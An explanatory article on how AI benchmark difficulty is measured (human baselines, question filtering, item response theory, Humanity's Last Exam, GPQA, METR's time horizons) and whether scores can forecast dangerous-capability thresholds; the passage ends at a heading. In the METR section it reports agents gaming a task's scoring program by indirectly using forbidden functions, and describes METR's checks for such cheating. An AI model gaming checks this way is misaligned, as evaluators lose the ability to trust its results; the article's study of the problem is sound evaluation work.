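# How AI benchmark difficulty is set, and whether benchmark results can forecast dangerous capabilities

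## Benchmarks, human baselines and dangerous-capability thresholds

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or simulated break-ins to a company network, and the score is usually the percentage that a system gets right. Since 2023, the largest AI developers have published safety frameworks that define levels of ability at which a system would need stronger safeguards, for instance because it could help someone build a biological weapon. Scores on many benchmarks have risen year after year, and forecasters have extended those trends to try to predict when AI will reach such levels. How well this can work depends on what makes a benchmark task hard and how the ability to solve it relates to the ability to do damage.

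The simplest benchmarks put a question to a language model, a program trained to produce text, and check its answer. Others test an agent, which is a model combined with a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands, read the results and take many steps towards a goal (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). The same model can perform much better or worse depending on the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing time. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance elicitation. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to describe their elicitation in detail, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether a low score is due to the model's limits or poor testing.

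### Hard for people, or hard for current systems

Benchmark designers judge difficulty against people or against existing AI systems, and some use both.

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. It can be a success rate or a completion time, which suits long jobs that most competent people finish eventually. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, timed skilled professionals on software tasks and used those times to derive the 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that a system is predicted to complete with 50% probability. Some designers also compare experts with novices. A question that both groups fail may just be obscure or badly written, but one that experts answer and novices miss probably requires expertise.

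The other method is to remove every task that current models already solve. Kwa and colleagues cite the question sets HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples, and object that this filtering biases comparisons with people because it selects for the particular weaknesses of the models used as the filter. The benchmark's difficulty also depends on when it was built. Models score near zero on release day because the tasks they could solve were removed, and a fast rise afterwards may partly reflect newer models that lack those weaknesses.

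Both kinds of benchmark eventually saturate, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Most saturate within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

### Why a percentage is not a distance

Suppose two benchmarks each have 100 tasks of the same three types, but in different proportions, and a developer replaces an older model with a newer one.

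| Sort of task | Older model solves | Newer model solves | Number in benchmark A | Number in benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 99% | 80 | 10 |
| Medium | 27% | 73% | 10 | 80 |
| Hard | 1% | 5% | 10 | 10 |

The same improvement in the model raises the expected score from 79% to 87% on benchmark A, a gain of 8 points, and from 31% to 69% on benchmark B, a gain of 38 points.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, describe a benchmark score as the model's success rate at each level of difficulty, averaged over the levels the tasks occupy. In 10 of the 25 popular benchmarks they checked, the tasks would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to be evenly spread. Eight had a gap at least that wide with no tasks in it. An even spread is only a neutral default, and a designer may have good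 reasons for another mix. Gaps are harder to justify because if a model improves only on tasks whose difficulty falls inside one, the score may not change, however often the evaluator repeats the test.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, offers a way round the problem. It estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together, from the record of who solved what. *AUDITA* (2026), a study that compares people and AI systems on questions about audio, uses the standard two-parameter version:

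P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b, the exponential is 1 and the chance of success is one half.

The percentages in the table above come from this formula, with a steepness (a) of 1, abilities (θ) of 0 for the older model and 2 for the newer, and difficulties (b) of −3, 1 and 5. On the medium tasks, θ − b is −1 for the older model, so its chance of success is 1/(1 + 2.72), or 27%. For the newer model, θ − b is 1, so its chance is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. With a steepness of 3, the models would have scored 5% and 95% on these tasks.

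The formula also implies that extending a straight line through percentage scores can give a poor forecast. On the hard tasks, increasing ability from 0 to 2 raises the success rate from 1% to 5%. Further steps of the same size raise it to 27%, 73% and 95%. A straight line through the first two scores would have predicted about 9% for the third, instead of 27%.

Ho and colleagues apply nearly the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to produce a capability index, a single scale for comparing models even if they never took the same test. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so they set the zero and the unit by reference to one benchmark, WinoGrande. They concede that it is not obvious what a capability of about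 2.6 means for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. They also expect the index to overstate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the available scores on those benchmarks are on the flat bottom of the curve. A single number also can't show specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

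### How human baselines go wrong

Difficulty measured on people seems more stable than difficulty measured on models, because people change more slowly, but "human level" depends on which people are tested. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two people attempted each task, and the baseline is the best attempt, which tends to rise with the number of people who try. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system could comfortably beat this second group and still lose to the first on the same tasks.

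Much of the current guidance draws on a 2025 review of human baselines by Kevin Wei and colleagues. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), the review found small or convenience samples, tests that differed between people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues turn many of the review's points into reporting requirements.

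- Too few people. If three out of five experts solve a task, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of experts in general runs from about 15% to about 95%. Almost any model would be statistically indistinguishable from that baseline.

- The wrong expertise. A doctorate in biology does not make someone a virologist, so a report should give the participants' specific fields and experience and say how it found them. Familiarity with the particular job matters too. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

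- Weak incentives. People who earn the same whether or not they try will often not try very hard. Their low scores make the model look more capable by comparison, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that the result may be an overstatement of risk.

- Unequal conditions. Time limits, internet access and specialist software all change what people can do, and evaluators sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money.

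Published reports rarely describe human baselines in enough detail for a reader to check them. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

### Dangerous-capability thresholds

A dangerous-capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator says a model needs stronger safeguards. Developers usually start from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a capability would lead to harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one of them.

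In biology, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. This threshold concerns uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. In cyber security, a model can reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help. In AI research, Google has a threshold for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

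These definitions describe what people or machines could do in the world and include no benchmark scores, so someone has to decide which test results would count as evidence of those abilities.

### What a dated forecast needs

In its simplest form, a forecast of when AI will cross a threshold is one line of arithmetic:

date of crossing = today + (threshold − present ability) / growth per year

If present ability is 2, the threshold is 5 and ability grows by one unit a year, ability will reach the threshold in three years. This forecast is meaningful only if four conditions hold.

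1. Scale. A given value stands for the same ability at every date from the earliest observation to the forecast date, whatever has changed in the benchmark's version, the agents' tools or the testing budget.

2. Trend. Ability keeps growing at the rate fitted to past systems, or departs from it in a way that the forecast allows for.

3. Placement. The threshold corresponds to a known value, or at least a known range, on that same scale.

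4. Harm link. A system that reaches this value on test tasks can also do the real-world work that the threshold describes, under the conditions that its users would face.

The scale condition can fail even between two versions of the same test. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared results for seven systems that METR had measured on both an older and a newer version of its time-horizon test. A doubling on the old version corresponded to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A forecaster who joined old results to new ones would therefore have counted part of the difference between the tests as progress. The size of the correction is uncertain, because the sample is small and the 95% interval for the factor runs from just over 2 to about 2.6.

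Forecasters usually check the trend condition with a back-test, in which they withhold some past data, fit the trend to the rest and see how well it predicts the withheld data. This can expose a bad method, but it cannot guarantee that whatever drove past growth will continue. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own extrapolation, which takes no account of causes. An error in the growth rate also throws the forecast off by more the further ahead it looks. If growth in the example above turns out to be half a unit a year, the three years become six.

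Errors in placing the threshold have a different effect. Many measures grow exponentially, and forecasters then quote a doubling time, the time in which the measure doubles along its fitted trend. With a doubling time of six months, setting the threshold ten times too low brings the forecast date forward by 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months, however far away the threshold is. A rough placement might therefore be good enough, provided the threshold can be placed at all. Anthropic (2026) reported, after more than two years of working with thresholds, that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It said that some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but that it could not establish whether they had passed it.

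The harm link is probably the hardest of the four to establish. Benchmarks have trouble even measuring the abilities they are named for. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found recurring choices of task and scoring that undermine claims based on the results.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm as the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. If an attack has several stages that must all work, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so five stages at 80% each give 33% overall. If a benchmark covers one of those stages and a new model raises it from 80% to 100%, the overall chance rises only to 41%. A model that removed the one stage at which nearly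 everyone fails would raise the overall chance far more, but a benchmark for a different stage would not measure that change.

Anterola and colleagues attached illustrative numbers to this calculation for cyber attacks, most of which were their own assumptions. They judged the public evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a figure. Anthropic describes the same difficulty with its own models. They pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

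## Exam questions chosen because current models fail them

Written exams are among the easiest tests to give a language model, because a program can mark thousands of answers in minutes. They also go out of date quickly, and designers then have to find questions that the newest models still get wrong. GPQA (2023) looked for questions that specialists answer correctly and other skilled people miss. Humanity's Last Exam (2025) kept questions that a panel of leading models had failed. Humanity's First Exam (2026) started with new questions that are easy for people and kept those that at least one model had missed at least once.

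### GPQA and the gap between experts and non-experts

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. David Rein and colleagues measured its difficulty by testing it on people, and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got only 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on average. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, got 39%.

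Each question has four options, so guessing alone earns 25% on average. As a crude model, suppose each test-taker can answer a share k of the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest. The expected score is then k + (1 − k)/4. Under this assumption, k was 53% for the experts, 19% for GPT-4 and 12% for the non-experts. These figures are further apart than the raw scores.

Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Choosing questions this way distorts the human baseline. If experts each have a 65% chance of answering any question in a set correctly, two of them will both be right on about 42% of the questions. On those questions, the two experts' recorded score would be 100%, but new experts would still score about 65%. The original checkers' answers therefore can't provide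 an expert baseline for Diamond, so new experts have to take the test.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September 2026, less than three years after the exam's release, because models had saturated it.

### Building Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, wanted an exam that would stay difficult for models for longer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built it.

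1. Submission. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions with short answers that a program could check. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

2. Model test. Before a writer could submit a question, several leading models tried it, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the answer was free-form, every model had to get it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, since it might have guessed. The team logged more than 70,000 attempts, from which about 13,000 questions went forward.

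3. Expert review. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored the questions in their own fields and suggested changes. Organisers and reviewers then picked the final set from the best ones. Reviewers did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

4. Release and pruning. Phan and colleagues published 3,000 questions in January 2025 and later reduced the set to 2,500. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, the team used models with web search to find questions that were too easy to look up, removed them and replaced some from a backup pool.

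Just under one in five attempts produced a question that the models failed, and fewer than a quarter of those questions appeared in the first public release. Phan and colleagues report no human score for the exam. Its questions are hard in the sense that a particular group of models from 2024 failed them and reviewers judged them suitable for graduate level or above.

### What happens when the same models try again

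Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so a filter that removes every question they solve also keeps some that they missed by chance. Suppose five models each have an independent 30% chance of answering any question correctly, and a designer keeps only the questions that all five miss. The chance that a question survives is 0.7^5, or 17%, so 10,000 submissions leave about 1,700. All five models scored zero on those questions, but if the designer tests the same models again, each will score about 30% without having improved.

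In practice, some questions are much harder than others. Let p be a model's chance of answering a question correctly on one try. If all five models have the same p on a given question and make their errors independently, the expected score on the rerun is:

average of p(1 − p)^5 / average of (1 − p)^5

Suppose the models have no chance on half of the 10,000 questions and a 30% chance on the other half. The filter keeps all 5,000 impossible questions and about 840 of the others. On the rerun, each model correctly answers 30% of those 840, or about 250 questions, which is 4% of the roughly 5,840 that remain.

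Humanity's Last Exam looks much more like this second case. When the filter models were rerun on the finished exam, they scored between 2.7% and 8%. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. Anyone who took the filter's zero as the starting point would have mistaken up to 8 points of luck for improvement. But the 8% that people usually quote as the first top score comes from the rerun, so the rise since then doesn't include this luck.

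Rerunning the models does not remove every bias. Suppose models A and B can each reliably solve half of all submitted questions, and whether A can solve a question is independent of whether B can. If the designer removes everything that A solves, A will score 0% on the remaining questions every time, and B will score 50%. B looks far better, though the two were equally good on the original pool. Requiring several models to fail weakens this effect, because the gaps specific to any one model matter less. The effect probably still helped later models somewhat, though it's unclear by how much.

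### From 8% to 74%

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would score above 50% on the exam by the end of 2025. The best models were getting close when Nature published the exam in January 2026, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

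Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, while the models that scored up to 8% in early 2025 had none. The 66-point difference therefore reflects both better models and access to tools. A model that can search the web can look up facts that the question writers expected it to know, and one that can run code can check its calculations. But tools probably explain less than half of the rise. Gemini 3 had already scored 40 points above the early 2025 maximum, and recent models do well without tools on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam.

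### Wrong answers in the key

Some questions stayed in the exam because a wrong answer key marked the models' correct answers as wrong. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key. Models rarely give the same wrong answer as the question writer, so nearly all of those 3,500 attempts would pass the filter and make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. The filter concentrates errors more when the questions are harder for models, and a reviewer with five minutes will not catch them all.

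In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using a literature-search agent and independent experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule that models had to fail each question. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

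Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, ran their own check and found less disagreement. In a revised version of their paper, they put the rate of expert disagreement with the official answers at 15.4% for the whole public set and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough, so much of the gap between the two audits may come from how many experts must object before a question counts as wrong.

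In the most thorough review, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions using experts and repeated attempts by strong models. They accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the written explanation, which has no effect on the score, and many of the uncertain questions may be fine, so the 73% of questions that were revised or left uncertain should not be read as the exam's error rate.

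One faulty question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. Test-takers had to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The official answer was less than 1, because computations on a graphics chip differ slightly in their numerical results. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so the grader would have marked a model wrong for applying the method correctly.

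Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only question set. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer they changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
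| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30% | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

Correcting the exam raised every model's score by 8 to 11 points, as much as the best model's entire score in early 2025. Some of this gain may have come from using models to help check the questions and propose repairs, which could have biased the new answers towards what models tend to say, although human experts made the final decisions.

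The table also gives a rough estimate of how many questions were faulty. GPT-5.2 gained 10 points overall and 38 points on the changed questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the text-only set. The scores of most other models give nearly the same figure.

With 26% of the questions faulty, a model that solved every sound question and no faulty one would score 74% on the original exam, almost exactly Claude Fable 5.2's score. The true maximum is probably higher, because the models in the table got 8% to 20% of the changed questions right even in their original form. At 20%, the maximum would be about 79%. With the lower error rate that Phan and colleagues found, it would be in the mid or high 80s. Either way, Claude Fable 5.2 may have far fewer than 26 points left to gain.

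HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis replaced the original exam with it in October 2026 and found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. Each model gets one try and no tools, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A forecaster can't simply add this score to the older series, because the questions are different. HLE-Diamond also already leaves little room for higher scores, so it may not be useful for long.

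### Humanity's First Exam

By 2026, models that could answer graduate-level questions were still making mistakes that most people would find absurd. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often this happens. They started with failures shared on social media, sorted them into basic skills such as counting objects and following instructions, and wrote new questions for each skill. In one example, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them.

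A question qualified if people could solve it easily without special knowledge, if a failure would look absurd, and if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter is far weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly every model had to fail. If each of the 20 attempts has a 98% chance of success, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. Questions that models almost always answer correctly can therefore easily qualify, so high scores on the finished exam are not surprising.

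Kelly and colleagues found 321 suitable questions, and the final exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variations, the average for those five fell to 86%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and the weakest of the 12 models highlighted in the paper scored 18.6%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

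How far the score falls depends partly on how much consistency the designer requires. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four out of four right 89% of the time and sixteen out of sixteen right 61% of the time.

Whether a model must succeed consistently or only once to be dangerous depends on the threat model. A single-try score could underestimate the danger from an attacker who can easily retry and can tell when an attempt has worked, since that attacker needs only one success. The same score could overestimate the danger when a long operation fails at the first mistake, because every step must succeed.

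### Rankings without a unit

Exams of this kind can rank models fairly well. In the *HLE-Verified* results, correcting hundreds of questions left the ranking unchanged, except that it separated two models that had been tied. The gaps between models were less stable. Claude Opus 4.5's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 5 points to 2 after the corrections, while DeepSeek's lead over Grok 4.1 grew from 5 points to 7.

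For rankings to be fair, the models should have the same tools and number of tries. Even then, a model used to filter the questions is at a disadvantage against one that wasn't. A score of 68% on 1,000 questions also has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points either way, so a lead of one or two points on HLE-Diamond is weak evidence that one model is better.

Setting a dangerous-capability threshold requires more than a ranking of models, and neither end of the scale on Humanity's Last Exam has a stable meaning. The bottom depends on which models were available in 2024 to filter the questions. If the organisers built a new exam today and used Claude Fable 5.2 as one of the filters, that model would score near zero on it without having lost any ability. The top depends on how many answers in the key are wrong. In between, the value of a point depends on how many questions of each difficulty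 happened to remain after filtering.

GPQA is somewhat better in this respect, because its human baselines give two of its scores a meaning outside the exam. A model that scores above 65% on the full set answers multiple-choice science questions better than the experts who took it. The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with viruses, also compares models with specialists. But outscoring experts on an exam does not measure uplift, which is what Anthropic's biological threshold concerns. Combining exams into a capability index does not make the scores easier to interpret, because the index's units are arbitrary too.

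A safety team can still use an exam to compare a new model with an older one it has studied in depth. If the older model was clearly below a threshold and the new one does no better on a range of relevant tests, the new one is probably below it too. This comparison doesn't help with a model that scores higher than every model the team has studied, because the team can't tell from the exam how much closer the model is to the threshold.

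## METR's time horizon: difficulty measured in human working time

METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in March 2025, measures an AI agent's ability in terms of a skilled person's working time, a unit that has meaning outside the test, unlike an exam score. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours, but the agent itself doesn't run for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

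### Tasks from one second to 30 hours

The 2025 paper combined three sets of tasks, 170 in all.

- HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cyber security and general reasoning. They take people between one minute and 30 hours.

- RE-Bench supplied seven research problems in machine learning, such as speeding up a calculation on a graphics chip. People get eight hours for each.

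- SWAA, short for Software Atomic Actions, supplied 66 single-step tasks that take between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote them to measure early models such as GPT-3, which scored zero on everything longer.

| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
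| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster on a graphics chip |

Unlike Humanity's Last Exam, METR's suite did not exclude tasks because models could solve them, and the SWAA tasks were written without seeing any model's results. But model ability still influences which tasks METR builds. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first-named author, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that the organisation mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. The difficulty of the suite's hardest tasks therefore depends partly on when METR built them.

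A program scores every task. If the score is a number rather than a pass or fail, METR sets a pass mark at human level. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### Timing the people

METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks, using a special web app because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, too much to time a two-second task accurately.

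The length of a task is the geometric mean of people's completion times on successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n completion times. If three people take 30 minutes, one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is 76 minutes and the ordinary average is 110 minutes. Completion times tend to differ by multiples, and one slow attempt raises the ordinary average much more than the geometric mean. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts models' results better.

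METR had no usable human completion time for 21 of the original tasks, so its researchers estimated one from quality-control runs and similar tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger suite of 228 tasks, released in January 2026. Experts estimated the times for 29% of these tasks, up from about 12% in the original suite, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

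### Running the agents and checking for cheats

METR first uses a separate set of development tasks to choose a scaffold for each new model and fix spurious failures. It then runs the agent on every task in the main suite, up to a limit on time and text. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six.

METR has put more effort into elicitation for some models than for others. For the 2025 paper, METR's engineers spent two to three weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave the other models the same scaffolds with at most minor changes. Kwa and colleagues therefore call their results a reasonable lower bound, and think some models may be somewhat more capable than they measured.

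Agents can also pass a task by exploiting the scoring program. One RE-Bench problem forbids certain programming functions, but some models used them indirectly, which the program could not detect. Kwa and colleagues judged that cheating made no meaningful difference to their results. METR now checks every evaluation for cheating. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and correct the scores.

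These checks can change the measured horizon substantially. Suppose an agent completes 26% of eight-hour tasks without cheating, and cheating raises its recorded rate to 36%. On a success curve like GPT-5's, that difference would raise the 50% horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about four hours.

### From success rates to a horizon

METR fits this curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

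Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of human time as difficulty. Difficulty is measured from human times, not model results, so one model's horizon doesn't depend on how other models performed. METR also gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

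For example, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, tdo, 2025). These two points determine the curve because it has only two unknowns, h and β.

1. 137 minutes is 5.5 times as long as 25 minutes, or 2.45 doublings.

2. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. At 50% the odds are even and the logarithm is 0.

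3. The log odds therefore fall by 1.39 over 2.45 doublings, which makes β about 0.565 per doubling.

4. An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer than the 137-minute horizon. The log odds there are −0.565 × 1.81, or −1.02, which corresponds to a success rate of about 26%.

The same curve predicts a 66% success rate on one-hour tasks and 9% on 40-hour tasks. It also implies a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but that figure is unreliable. Kwa estimates in his note for METR that measuring 99% reliability would require about 300 very diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, a perfect model could not reach 99%.

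A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may solve some of them every time and others never. According to METR, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

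This limits how much someone can gain by retrying. If each attempt at an eight-hour task had an independent 26% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. In reality, retrying would do little for tasks that the model always fails.

### The trend from 2019 to 2026

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because easy tasks in the suite would raise every model's horizon together and hardly change the rate.

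Models' time horizons soon became too long for METR's task suite to measure precisely. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote for METR that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

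METR published a harder suite, TH2, in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

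With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 10 a year, compared with 3.4 at the rate in the 2025 paper. Much of that acceleration came before the new suite. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart. That figure must describe the chart's recent models, since the whole series from 2019 gave seven months. The change of tasks could explain the remaining drop from four months to 3.6. For instance, if the time horizon grew by a factor of 2.3 on the new tasks each time it doubled on the old ones, a doubling time of four months on the old tasks would be 3.3 months on the new ones.

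### Why the intervals widen near the top

A 50% horizon is easiest to measure when the suite has many tasks around that length and the agent solves some and fails others. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. Only 19 tasks in the suite were estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, by Cotra's count.

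The effect is easy to reproduce with made-up numbers. Suppose a suite has 20 independent eight-hour tasks and the success curve falls as steeply as GPT-5's.

- If an agent solves 10 of the 20, the best estimate of its horizon is eight hours. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from 27% to 73%, which translates into a horizon between about 2.4 and 27 hours.

- If it solves 18 of the 20, the best estimate is about 120 hours. The interval for the success rate runs from 68% to 99%, and the horizon could be anywhere from about 20 hours to more than 1,700.

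In the second case the agent's success rate never falls to 50% on any task in the suite, so the horizon comes entirely from extending the curve. Solving 19 tasks instead of 18 then changes the estimate by a large factor. The interval also extends much further above the estimate than below it, as it does for Opus 4.6, because the data can rule out a weak model but can barely distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

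METR calculates its intervals by drawing thousands of random resamples of task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve each time. Some resamples leave out most of the tasks the model failed, which produces very long horizons. More runs of the same tasks would hardly narrow the intervals, because a model's runs on a task usually have the same result. METR needs more long tasks, and these are expensive, since somebody has to spend days doing each one to time it.

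Such an interval is still useful for some purposes. A safety team can tell from a range of 5.3 to 66 hours that a model can do an hour of software work, but not whether it can do 40 hours of it.

### How far the human times can be wrong

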